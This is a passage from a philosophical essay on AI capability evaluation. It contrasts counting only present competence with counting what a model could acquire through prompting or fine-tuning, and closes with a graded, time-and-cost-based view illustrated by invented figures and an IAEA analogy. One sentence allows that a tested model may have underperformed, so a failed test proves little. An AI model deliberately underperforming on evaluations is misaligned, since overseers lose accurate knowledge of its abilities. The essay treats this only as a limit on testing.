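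They do rule out rigged prompts, in which the user supplies the answer and the model repeats it, such as a prompt containing a finished translation of the test sentence. A grammar seems different, because the model has to apply it to sentences that are not in it. But it may be hard to confirm this with their behavioural test, since they note that any change to the input may matter for translation. An assessor might then have to study the model's internal computation, which they also allow as evidence.

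A defender of the present-competence view could avoid some of this generosity by holding the equipment fixed. Harding and Sharadin describe *deployment-specific* abilities, for which the assessor varies only what could vary in actual use. On a commercial website, that may be only the prompt. In their example, a model has a harmful skill but sits behind a perfect content filter. The model keeps its general ability, but neither the model nor the combined system of model and filter has the ability as deployed. This is closer to what the present-competence view needs, but it does not exclude the grammar, because a website user can paste one into the prompt.

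They also treat fine-tuning less strictly than the talk of two models suggests. In a footnote, they argue that fine-tuning a model does not differ in kind from training a new model that starts with the old one's weights, so they see no principled way to call the result the same model. But they add that if fine-tuning produces a skill with very little computation compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had the skill. So their account does not imply that every skill a model shows after fine-tuning is new.

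There are good reasons to treat the weights as the boundary of the model. The weights persist when the context is cleared, exact copies of them behave alike under the same conditions, and an assessor can record which version she tested. But this boundary does not match the difference between having a skill and acquiring it. The same grammar could go into the prompt or, suitably prepared, into the training data, and the same translations might come out. If the grammar is in the prompt, the original model counts as having been able to translate all along, but if it is in the training data, the original model may have been unable to. A prompt that took a linguist ten years to write would count as a background condition, while ten minutes of fine-tuning would create a different model. Harding and Sharadin's own rule of thumb doesn't solve this problem either, since it would make an instruction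 that a company inserts into every conversation part of the model if every evaluation included it. The boundary is useful for keeping records of tests, but an assessor who uses it for more than that needs a further argument.

### Whether only present competence can be tested

One argument for counting only present competence is that assessors can test claims about it. The system exists, they can run it on the problems, and another team can repeat the work. A claim about what a model could acquire concerns a system that may not exist yet, and its truth may depend on data nobody has collected and on the skill of the people doing the training. With enough data and skill, a team could perhaps train most models to do most things. A list of everything each model could acquire would then hardly distinguish one model from another. This worry is close to the objection that every computer can potentially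 do anything.

The argument also applies to advertising. A company that sells a translation model should not advertise a language just because a buyer could train the model to translate it. Buyers want to know what the product does on delivery, and a test of present competence measures that.

However, researchers can test learning too. They can give a model the grammar and then test it on sentences that are not in it, or fine-tune a copy for a fixed amount of computation and measure how much it improves. Harding and Sharadin themselves suggest that the computation needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard a capability is to bring out. A defender may answer that such an experiment produces a new system and establishes only that system's present competence. But it also shows that this much training was enough for the old system to reach that competence.

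Present competence is also harder to test than the argument assumes. A success can show that a model has a skill, but a failure shows much less, because the assessor may have missed the right prompt or the model may have underperformed. Harding and Sharadin think that some capabilities will resist any standard test. Their examples include original scientific discovery, which people understand poorly, and the design of new pathogens, where creating the model could itself be dangerous. In safety work the important claim is often that a model *cannot* do something, and under both views that claim depends on a limited search. The search for present competence is smaller, which is a reason to report it separately and with more confidence, but only a weak reason to leave everything else out.

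### The potential president

The philosopher S. I. Benn pointed out that being a potential president of the United States does not give someone command of its army. He was writing about abortion, which some people oppose on the grounds that a fetus has a right to life because it is a potential person. Manninen (2007), in *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential*, quotes a similar example from Peter Singer: Prince Charles, then heir to the throne, did not yet have the rights of a king. She also quotes David Boonin, who calls it a logical error to assume that an individual who potentially has a property already has it.

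The argument as applied to AI is that a model which could learn to design a pathogen cannot yet design one, and nobody should treat it as if it can. If developers had to apply the strictest safeguards to every model that might one day need them, they would end up restricting models that never became dangerous. They could also reasonably complain that they were being restricted because of what other people might do.

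Manninen replies that these examples work only because someone must actually be a king or a president to have the powers in question. Potential can count when actual status isn't required. People who are well but may fall ill have a claim to health insurance now, because it may be too late to arrange once they are ill. They do not have a claim to treatment, since putting a healthy arm in a cast does no good. Similarly, a child has a claim to lessons in long division years before she has much use for it. Manninen concludes that a potential X may have the same right as an actual X if having the right would benefit it and being denied the right would harm it.

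Her conclusion about the fetus is contested, but the argument here does not depend on it. Her examples are also looser than her definition of potential, which covers only what a thing *will* become if it lives long enough. A caterpillar fits that definition, but a healthy person with insurance may never need it. The looser examples are more useful for thinking about risk, because an insurer needs to believe only that illness is reasonably likely and would be costly, not that it fulfils anybody's nature.

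Benn's argument is about rights and powers that come with a position. Risk is about what may happen later, so it would be strange to assess it without considering what things may become. A potential president does not command the army, but the Secret Service protects major candidates before the election. The distinction between insurance and treatment suggests a similar one for AI. An assessor could ask a developer to guard the weights of a model that might acquire a dangerous skill, without demanding every restriction that would suit a model that already has it. Benn's argument still works against anyone who describes the first model as having the skill, or treats the two models alike without giving a further reason.

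### Testing again when things change

Defenders of the present-competence view have a better answer to the complaint that they ignore the future. An assessor can test the system again whenever the developer fine-tunes it, connects it to new tools or learns of a better way to prompt it. This fits well with Harding and Sharadin's way of counting models, which treats a fine-tuned model as a new one, so it needs its own evaluation. Nobody has to predict which skills the system will acquire, so the assessor can avoid raising false alarms or giving false reassurance about them.

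An assessor can divide a changing deployment into short periods and treat the system as fixed within each one. At the start of each period, she tests the system under conditions slightly more favourable to the dangerous skill than those she expects. If a result is alarming, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the system.

Counting only present competence works only if the developer keeps the model under its own supervision. Someone has to know that the system has changed, the next test has to come before the new skill can do harm, and the developer has to be able to act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own secure servers can meet these conditions, though it needs to test often if the model can pick up skills quickly. The company can no longer meet them if someone steals the weights.

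A developer that publishes the weights deliberately gives up this supervision. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download a copy and fine-tune it without telling the assessor. The assessor can't find all the copies, and the developer can't recall them. A test on the day of release might use a team of experts to stand in for a lone attacker with the methods available at the time. Such a team would have much more difficulty standing in for everyone who will work on the model over the following years, with methods not yet invented. Later tests may still be worthwhile, since they can warn people about what the copies can now do, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish.

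The developer could fine-tune copies of the model before release and test them too. This seems sensible but is hard to justify on the present-competence view, because the skills found this way belong to the fine-tuned copies and, on a strict reading, should not affect the assessment of the original. A defender could reply that the danger comes from releasing the model, and that the original still lacks the capability. This reply keeps the strict account of capability but gives up the claim that risk also depends only on present competence, since the developer would be judging one set of weights by what other people could turn it into.

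## The case for counting what a system can acquire

Before publishing a model, a developer may fine-tune copies of it to find out what other people could turn it into. That developer already treats the skills a model could acquire as relevant to risk. The *acquisition view* generalises this practice, and holds that assessors should count a system's ability to acquire skills and resources when they judge what it can do and how dangerous it is.

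Defenders of this view can agree that being able to acquire an ability does not mean already having it, so a model that could learn a rare language does not know it yet. They say that being able to learn the language is nonetheless a fact about the model now, just as Broad's iron bar differs from the copper bar before anyone has magnetised it. An assessor who recorded only what the two bars attract today would miss this difference.

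### Intelligence as efficient learning

The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). This is nearly the modern definition of a second-order ability. François Chollet gave the idea a mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

He objects to tests that measure skill alone, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited examples, and the result may be useless for anything else. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) makes a similar point about a machine that only looks up stored answers, which would appear to learn any regularity if it had infinitely many examples.

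Chollet therefore attributes skill to a *skill program* and intelligence to the *intelligent system* that produces it. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. During training, the system receives a series of situations from a task, called its *curriculum*, and gets feedback on its responses. After training, the last skill program it produced must respond to new situations without the system's help.

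Chollet defines the intelligence of a system *IS* over a chosen range of tasks, its *scope*, as follows:

$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the assessor places on solving it.
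- $C$ is a curriculum and $P_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill.
- $GD_{IS,T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the new situations demand more than the training situations did.
- $P_{IS,T}$ is the system's prior knowledge of the task, and $E_{IS,T,C}$ is the experience it gains from the curriculum.

A system scores highly if it reliably acquires valuable skills on tasks that demand a lot of generalisation, starting with little relevant knowledge and receiving little relevant information.

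All three quantities in the fraction use *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. They are defined relative to the shortest program that would solve the task. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system held at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system received during training, divided by that program's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program's information that would still be missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training situations perfectly.

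Chollet uses points on a line to show that the simplest account of past cases can leave out something that later cases need. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". A very short rule, "true if greater than zero", fits both, but it fails on a third point at −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would have labelled the third point correctly.

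In an invented example, two learners face the same task, each with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and prior knowledge of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.8, and the second, a slower learner, needs 1.8. (Experience can exceed 1 because information that a learner fails to absorb counts again when the curriculum repeats it.) The fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 for the first learner and 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25 for the second. If the first learner's successful curricula came up only half the time, its figure would also fall to 0.25.

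No general method can compute algorithmic complexity exactly, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), was the first in a series that now includes ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and draw the missing grid for a new case. Neither the test-taker nor its developer should have seen the puzzles before. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

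The definition also does not cover all of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) observes that a deployed system that has stopped learning has zero current acquisition efficiency but not zero intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likewise accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The acquisition view can accommodate both points because it counts the ability to learn in addition to present competence.

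A more serious difficulty is that Chollet's measure can give the more dangerous of two models the lower score. Suppose a model already has nine-tenths of the knowledge needed for a dangerous skill and could learn the rest from a short document. Its prior knowledge lowers its score, because Chollet wants to credit learning and not what the developer built in. Yet someone worried about the skill should be more concerned about this model than about a very fast learner that would have to start from nothing.

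### How quickly and how probably

An assessor with a particular skill in mind therefore needs to know both how close the system is to having it and how well the system learns in general. Chollet's formula leaves out time, computation and energy, though he lists them as possible additions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes an extension that divides the competence gained by the combined data, energy, development and time used. It then multiplies the result by a term for how well the system keeps itself going, because the paper is mainly about living things.

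Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, note that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become, and they see no reason in principle to treat machines differently. In their account, a *potential ability* usually refers to how quickly and how likely a system is to attain the ability. Both are matters of degree, so a six-year-old can have a greater potential ability to read than a newborn, even if neither can read yet.

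Their definitions cover permanent and temporal potentials, both for machines that interact with their surroundings and for machines that do not. Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe (2012) had called temporal potentials transitory in an earlier report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines*. The definitions also show how much potential abilities depend on the *environment distribution*, meaning which environments a machine might meet and how probable each one is. A model that often receives grammar books is more likely to learn to read a rare language than an identical copy that receives only customer complaints.

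This approach suits the acquisition view well because it gives the assessor something to estimate. The comparison with animals is of limited help, though. We can predict what a puppy will become because we have seen many dogs grow up, but there may be no similar models whose development we have already observed. Unlike with a puppy, however, assessors can make twenty copies of a model, train each in a slightly different way, and record how many acquire the skill and how long it takes. The result would still hold only for the kinds of training they tried.

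In his 2014 survey of the field, *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo described the analysis of potential intelligence as "still in a very incipient stage". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe discuss whether engineers should design machines to be intelligent or potentially intelligent. A potentially intelligent machine might do very little on its first day, so a test of present competence would be least informative about the machines designed to rely most on learning.

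### Two systems with the same map

*Map Users and Mapmakers*, a recent preprint (Wu, 2026), argues that tests of a system's present competence, however thorough, may not reveal its ability to learn.

Two hypothetical systems hold the same accurate map of six named locations and the passages between them, and use the same procedure to find routes. Both can work out from the map whether any two locations connect directly, whether one is reachable from another, and which route is shortest, so they can find routes that the mapmaker never thought of. Both then receive reports about a different network on the same six locations, which state whether each of the fifteen possible connections exists. One system records the reports in a new map, while the other keeps its old map and continues to reason correctly about it.

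The formal version works for any finite family of things to be represented, provided that some question distinguishes each pair and that every admissible set of reports fits only one of them. The proof is short:

1. Both systems start with the same representation and the same procedure for answering questions from it, so they give the same answer to every question about the original network.
2. When reports of a new network arrive, the first system replaces its representation with the one that the reports identify. The second leaves its representation unchanged.
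3. Choose a new network for which at least one question has a different answer. After the reports, the first system answers that question correctly and the second gets it wrong.

So even asking every possible question about the original network would not distinguish the two systems, because the difference lies in a procedure that none of those questions uses. Fifteen possible connections allow 32,768 different networks. The first system can acquire the ability to navigate all of them, while the second can only ever navigate one.

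Past learning does not show that a system can still learn, either. Wu allows that both systems may have learned the original map themselves before someone disabled the learning mechanism in one of them. Similarly, a language model's training shows that the training procedure could produce the model's skills, but not that the finished model can acquire more.

Wu then separates learning from a full description and learning from evidence. In this example, devices have four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge), and one of six possible rules decides which devices belong to a category. One system can install any of the six rules when someone states it and then classify every device correctly, so it has acquired something new. Yet it may be unable to work out the rule from labelled examples, even when they leave only one candidate. Six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the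 rule, although they leave ten of the sixteen kinds of device unseen. A system that can learn from supplied examples may still be unable to choose informative ones, since a learner given sixteen questions could ask about the same device every time. It may also forget the rule after a reset.

Wu applies the distinction to Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. They intervened on its internal states and found evidence that it represents the board and uses this representation to predict moves. This evidence supports crediting the model with an ability to apply what it has learned about Othello, but leaves open whether the trained model could infer the rules of another game from examples of play.

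Tests of conversation have had a similar weakness. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that Turing saw learning as inherent to intelligence, yet his imitation test is not especially good at detecting learning during the test.

Wu's argument is sound but limited. It shows that complete skill with one map does not entail an ability to make another, and Wu says it does not diagnose any actual neural network. In real models the two might usually occur together, and high scores on ordinary tests would then be decent evidence of an ability to learn. Wu accepts such evidence when something connects the two, such as a known mechanism or a record of success at learning tasks. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly they are connected in current models.

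A defender of the present-competence view can also accept the whole argument. The first system can make a new map from reports *now*, so an assessor could add this to the list of present competences and test it. This reply is fair, but it concedes most of what defenders of the acquisition view use the example to show. The assessor would have to test learning as well as performance, and the entry "can make a map of any network on six locations from reports" covers 32,767 networks that the system cannot yet navigate. The two sides would still disagree about whether those networks should affect the judgement of the system before any reports arrive.

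### Whether every computer can potentially do everything

The main objection to the acquisition view is that it counts far too much. A *universal* computer can carry out any computation once it has the right program, and ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory. If a machine has a potential ability whenever some input would give it the ability, then an office laptop has the potential to translate every language, play chess like a grandmaster and design pathogens, as long as some program that fits on it can do these things. Other office laptops have the same potential, so it cannot help anyone tell a dangerous system from a harmless one.

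A universal machine can also be simple. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) mentions some with fewer than two dozen rules. If the widely held Church–Turing thesis about what counts as a computation is right, such a machine can already express every possible computation, so its expressive power cannot grow. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) asks whether such a machine could acquire any ability if it were properly "educated" and we ignored speed. He asks the same about humans, who are universal machines "in a way", and remarks that positive answers would be comforting, at least in theory. But they would be a problem for anyone trying to rank AI systems by what they might acquire.

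The usual reply is that we should take speed into account, along with how likely the machine is to acquire the ability and where the program comes from. Each of these considerations partly answers the objection.

Speed alone does little to separate systems, since installing a chess program takes seconds and a laptop therefore acquires chess much faster than any child does. Likelihood is more useful because it rules out cases that depend on extreme luck. If a blank machine received random binary digits, the chance that the first thousand matched a particular thousand-digit program would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But people install programs on laptops on purpose, so the laptop's chance of acquiring chess is high too. The two tests begin to separate systems when nobody has the finished program. The laptop then can't acquire the skill until somebody writes one, while a system that can learn from examples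 might acquire it within a week.

This is why the source of the program matters. *What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* distinguishes a universal *programmable* machine, which some procedure can put into any required state, from a universal *learning* machine, whose procedure also fits our intuitive notion of learning. Two such machines could reach the same state by different routes. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes Turing as considering both routes, reaching universality from either an "organized" or an "unorganized" machine. Chollet's measure of experience is a more exact criterion than intuition because it measures how much relevant information came from outside. A few examples may provide much less information than a finished program, which provides everything the machine lacked.

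Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. A model that translates with the help of a grammar relies heavily on the linguist who wrote it, but still has a lot to do itself. In Wu's terms, it learns mainly from a description. This is easier in some ways than working out the grammar from conversations, but it is still a kind of acquisition, and an office laptop without a language model would fail at it.

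The reply therefore succeeds for judging intelligence, but the source of a skill matters less for judging risk, because a victim is no better off if the attacker's system downloaded its skill ready-made. Here the acquisition view avoids triviality by comparing a model with the other means people have. If a finished attack program is already available and runs on any laptop, the danger comes mainly from the program, and restricting one laptop would achieve nothing. A model deserves attention of its own when it makes acquiring the skill quicker, cheaper or more likely than those other means do.

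Defenders of the acquisition view who give this reply can no longer treat a potential ability as a fixed property of a machine that an assessor can simply check for, because speed and likelihood depend on who has the system and what they are likely to give it. The objection still applies to anyone who says without qualification that a system "could acquire" a skill, since in that loose sense the laptop could acquire it too.

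### What the system will be able to do by then

Risk is a reason to count what a system can acquire, however intelligence is defined. A risk assessment covers a period, such as the year after a model's release. If someone uses the model to cause harm in the ninth month, the harm depends on what the model can do then, including anything it has learned or obtained since the assessment. An assessor who considers only what the model can do on the first day therefore leaves out part of the risk, unless she has reason to think its abilities will not change.

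Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of one of two models, both of which fail every test of a dangerous skill. Outsiders could give the first model that skill with a week of fine-tuning on public data, but no training they could afford would give it to the second. On the present-competence view, the two models pose the same risk from this skill because neither has it, a conclusion that would be hard to defend to the people affected by the release.

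A forecast of harm has to include what other people will probably do with a system, even if the developer may be right to object that whoever did the fine-tuning would be to blame. A gunsmith who knows that a buyer can convert a replica into a working gun in an hour knows something about the risk of selling it, even if the law would punish only the buyer. The developer's objection is stronger if hardly anyone would want to do the training, and an assessor should then give the acquirable skill little weight.

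Repeated testing on the developer's own servers answers much of the argument, but the developer still has to choose how often to test. Monthly tests might be enough for a model that gains skills only when engineers retrain it, but far too infrequent for one that can pick up a skill from a document mid-conversation. To set the interval, the developer has to estimate how quickly the model could acquire the skill.

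## The case for grading by time, cost and means

Lewis (1976) says in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because his larynx and nervous system are suitable for it and the ape's are not. He then warns the reader not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he can't speak Finnish, having never learned it.

Lewis argues that it can be true both that he can speak Finnish and that he can't. On his account, something can happen if it is *compossible* with certain facts, meaning that it could happen while those facts stayed as they are. Speaking Finnish is compossible with the facts about Lewis's anatomy, but not with those facts plus his lack of training. Context usually settles which facts a speaker has in mind, but not always. Lewis applies this account to a story about Tim, who travels back to 1920 to shoot his grandfather. Tim can kill him given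 the facts about his good rifle, clear shot and practice, but not if the facts include his grandfather living until 1957. Lewis allows either choice of facts, but not switching between them in the middle of an argument.

People who disagree about what an AI system can do are often holding different facts fixed. A model can read a rare language it has never seen if we hold only its weights fixed, since the prompt could include a grammar, but not if we also hold fixed that the prompt contains no grammar. A more technical word would not help, since Lewis finds the same ambiguity in "ability", "capacity", "power" and "potentiality".

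If we hold very few facts fixed, we will conclude that an office laptop can do almost anything. Lewis's fatalist holds all the facts fixed, including those about the future, and infers that people can do only what they will in fact do. Under the *graded view*, anyone who says what a system can do must state the conditions, and an acquirable ability counts for more the sooner and more cheaply it could be acquired.

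### The five things a claim must state

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to Lewis's account. He takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and it is logically possible for a person who has never learned Finnish to speak it. Adding the laws of nature to the fixed facts would not fully fix the account, because an untrained speaker might still produce a correct Finnish sentence by an enormous fluke. Training makes success likely, so a useful claim about ability also has to include how reliable the success must be.

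Lewis's example leaves other things open too. With a teacher, a year and the money for lessons, he might well have learned Finnish. If a colleague had said in 1976 that Lewis could hold a conversation in Finnish by the following summer, given daily lessons, somebody could have checked. On the graded view, a claim about an AI system should state five things:

- the bearer, such as the weights alone, the model in its harness, or the model with a particular user
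- the time by which it would succeed
- the inputs it would receive, such as a grammar or solved examples
- the resources that anyone may spend on it, including money, computation, tools and skilled labour
- the standard of success, such as how many test sentences it must translate correctly.

Wu and *Physical AI* (2026) give similar lists. *Physical AI* defines the limit of a system's capability by a performance standard, holding computation, human help and safety constraints fixed.

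Here are two claims in this form, with made-up figures. A model in its usual harness can translate 80 of 100 unseen sentences acceptably today, given a published grammar and ten dollars' worth of computation. After three engineers spend two weeks fine-tuning it on 5,000 translated sentences, it can translate 95 without the grammar. Both claims can be true, and neither requires deciding whether the fine-tuned model is still the same model.

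The bearer of the ability comes first because it determines what counts as an input. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) considers a program that writes prompts for a language model, checks the model's answers and decides whether to try again. The program's prompts are part of the system's own work if the bearer is the program and model together, but they are outside help if the bearer is the model alone. Sunehag advises keeping the same boundary throughout a comparison.

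Inputs and resources need separate entries because one can replace the other. Sunehag describes a program that searches for a particular string of binary digits by testing every candidate in order. If the string has 20 digits and comes last, the program needs 1,048,576 tests. Each digit supplied in advance halves the search, so a ten-digit hint reduces it to 1,024 tests. Whether the program can find the string in an hour may therefore depend on the hint.

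Resources can also make up for poor reliability. In another of Sunehag's examples, one model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%, and every attempt costs the same. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the weaker model needs 22 attempts and the stronger needs five. Either can therefore reach 90% if something can recognise a correct answer, but the weaker model costs more than four times as much. A success rate also depends on how varied the tests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Simon Kittle's distinction between *global* abilities, which an agent can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, and *local* ones. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a fairly local ability, and a test held entirely in those conditions would not reveal that limitation.

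The entry for time is more controversial. *Just aware enough* (2026) holds that generic abilities are not tied to times, and contrasts the general ability to draw a house with the ability to draw one right now. A person who can draw houses need not be about to draw one, but she learned to do it at some point and may lose the ability later, so we can still ask when she has it.

Sunehag defines an *acquisition depth* for abilities that a system does not yet have. It is roughly the least work needed to bring the system into a state with the required capability, given very little outside information. It measures how hard an ability is to acquire, which Broad's numbered orders of disposition do not. In practice, a successful attempt gives only an upper bound on the depth, because nobody can be sure that less work would not have been enough.

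### Two systems over a year

In this invented example, system A succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts and cannot learn. System B succeeds in 2%, but each month it has a 10% chance of acquiring a skill that permanently raises its success rate to 70%.

The chance that B still lacks the skill after *t* months is 0.9 multiplied by itself *t* times. Its expected success rate is therefore

$$s(t) = 0.02 \times 0.9^t + 0.70 \times (1 - 0.9^t) = 0.70 - 0.68 \times 0.9^t$$

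If the monthly chance is only 1%, 0.99 takes the place of 0.9.

| Months | A | B, 10% monthly chance | B, 1% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 30% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 33.9% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 30% | 50.8% | 9.7% |
| 24 | 30% | 64.6% | 16.6% |

On the first day, A is fifteen times as likely to succeed as B. If B has a 10% chance of learning each month, it overtakes A just after five months, and its chance of success is about 51% after twelve. If B's monthly chance of learning is 1%, its chance of success is about 10% after twelve months, and it needs more than four years to catch up. Judging only by present competence would badly underrate the fast learner, but ranking every system that can learn above every system that can't would overrate the slow learner for any decision about the coming year.

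The 51% is an average, and no single copy of B would succeed at that rate. If a hundred copies learned independently, about 72 would have the skill after a year and succeed in 70% of attempts, while the other 28 would still succeed in 2%.

The comparison also depends on the period assessed. Suppose someone makes one attempt with each system at the end of each month. Over six months, A would succeed 1.8 times on average and the fast-learning B about 1.3 times. Over twelve months, A would succeed 3.6 times and B 4.0 times. B's success rate is higher from the sixth month, but its total doesn't pass A's until the tenth. An assessor worried about a single attack late in the year should therefore look at the success rate at that time, while one worried about many small harms should look at the total.

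The two columns for B could also describe a single system with different owners. For example, its monthly chance of acquiring the skill might be 10% if the owner spends $10,000 a month on fine-tuning and 1% if the owner spends $500. The assessor then has to ask who is likely to get hold of the system and how much they would spend.

Retesting limits the danger if the developer can withdraw the system. Suppose B has a 10% chance of acquiring the skill each month, on average halfway through the month. Suppose also that every test detects the skill if B has it, and that the developer then withdraws B the same day. Without tests, B would run with the skill for an average of 5.2 months of the year. Testing every three months would reduce this to about 1.1 months, and testing every month to about eleven days.

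Those figures depend heavily on the tests being perfect. If each monthly test had a 50% chance of missing the skill, a copy that acquired it would run for about a month and a half before being detected, instead of half a month. If the test missed the skill for the same reason every time, repeating it would not help. An evaluation's findings also become incomplete if the system later gains tools or responsibilities, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

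### How nuclear inspectors use conversion times

Nuclear inspectors have used a scheme of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civil nuclear programmes to weapons. Its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* distinguishes direct use material, such as plutonium, from indirect use material, such as low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it could be used in a weapon. The IAEA monitors low-enriched uranium too, but allows more time to detect a diversion.

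The IAEA glossary estimates a *conversion time* for each form of material, the time a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a nuclear explosive. The estimates below come from the 2022 edition, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
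| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap containing them | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times are based on the stated assumptions that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The assumptions may well be false for most states, but the agency assumes it cannot rule out such facilities when it plans its standard inspections.

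Conversion times help to determine how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion. According to the 2001 edition, detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no undeclared material or activities. The agency also works out the plausible routes to weapons material. In one route in the 2022 glossary, a state diverts spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the product to metal at a hidden site. The agency analyses what is technically possible without judging whether the state intends to do it. An assessor could similarly list the ways a model might acquire a dangerous skill, estimate how long each would take, and schedule tests accordingly.

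Estimates for AI systems would be much less secure, however. Engineers know the physical steps from uranium to a metal component, and they can check their estimates against past weapons programmes. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) compares the IAEA's 7–10 days for metal with the work on the Hiroshima bomb, and calculates that Los Alamos made the last of its uranium parts in nine days or less. The IAEA also gave the same conversion times in 2001 and 2022. Nobody knows nearly as accurately how quickly AI systems acquire dangerous skills, and an estimate could go out of date within months if someone published a better training method.

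Model weights also differ from plutonium in that they can be copied. When a state diverts plutonium, inspectors can look for a shortfall in the declared store, but copying a model's weights creates no shortfall because the original stays in place. If one copy then acquires a skill through fine-tuning, its owner can duplicate that copy as often as the available computers allow.

### When nobody knows the monthly chance

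In the example, B's 10% chance of acquiring the skill each month was an assumption. In a real case nobody would know the figure, and a critic could fairly object that a formula only makes a guess look more scientific.

But leaving the figure out is also a guess, because a forecast that ignores learning treats the monthly chance as zero. Few people would defend zero for a model that others are free to fine-tune. Not every decision needs a precise figure, either. A and B would be equally likely to succeed after twelve months if B's monthly chance were about 4.3%. An assessor with good reason to think the true figure is well above or below this can say which system will be more dangerous by then.

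Experiments can narrow the range, though they may need to be large. Suppose a developer runs 20 copies of B for a month in realistic conditions and none acquires the skill. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only monthly chances above about 14%, so the 10% in the example would still be possible. To rule out anything above 1%, the developer would need to run about 300 copies and see none acquire the skill. Researchers have measured what some kinds of further training cost and how much they improve a model, so an assessor already has some data to work from.

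These limits would not hold for a method that nobody tried, and such a method might work on every copy at once. The experiments can also overstate the rate of learning. *Physical AI* warns that a system may succeed at a previously untested task because it already had the competence. An assessor who introduces new tasks each month should also try them on an earlier version of the system before counting a success as learning.

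When no estimate is good enough, the assessor can follow the IAEA and plan for an unfavourable case, though this may be harder for her than for nuclear inspectors. Even a state that has prepared everything needs about a week to make the metal parts, so the inspectors can assume the worst about its facilities and still count on having that week. A model that might learn the skill from one document may need only minutes. Planning for that case would mean monitoring the model continuously or controlling which documents it receives.

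The graded view is most useful when a system would take weeks or months to acquire an ability, which leaves time to measure its progress. If the chance of acquiring the ability within a month could plausibly be anything from almost zero to near certainty, an honest assessor would have to report that range, and a developer could not decide what to do from the range alone.

### Who chooses the period and the budget

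Someone also has to choose the period and the budget. Judged by the chance of success at the end of the period, A is more dangerous over three months and the fast-learning B over a year. A company could choose a short period and a small budget and declare its model safe, while a critic could choose ten years and the resources of a national laboratory. Because the view allows both choices, it may seem unable to determine whether a model is safe.

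The other two views also depend on a choice of limits, though an unstated one. Counting only present competence sets the period at zero, and counting whatever a system could ever acquire removes the limits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point about rival definitions of intelligence, where the verdict depends partly on how strict a definition someone chooses. Even an ordinary test score involves a choice, since evaluators may mean it as an average or as an estimate of some underlying skill. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes that evaluators justify such decisions on an "Evaluation Card", where they could also record the period and the budget.

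Some comparisons between systems come out the same whatever cutoff is chosen. Sunehag says that one system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance that the other can, with no more work. The same idea can be applied to time. A third system that starts at 30%, like A, and might also learn would be at least as dangerous as A over every period, provided that learning never lowered its performance. A company could not reverse that ranking by choosing a convenient date. The graded view leaves the order of two systems open only where their curves cross, as they do for A and the fast-learning B.

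Where they do cross, an assessor can often base the period on the decision being made. If a regulator is deciding whether to approve a hosted model for a year, a year is the natural choice. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, so she has reason to consider a much longer period and to base the budget on what a plausible attacker could afford. People may still disagree about which attackers are plausible. An assessor can fix the period and budget before the tests to prevent people from choosing the assumptions that produce the answer they want. *A Matter of Time* similarly requires researchers who use its measure of learning to fix the reference costs and their weights in advance, and to report each cost separately alongside the combined score.

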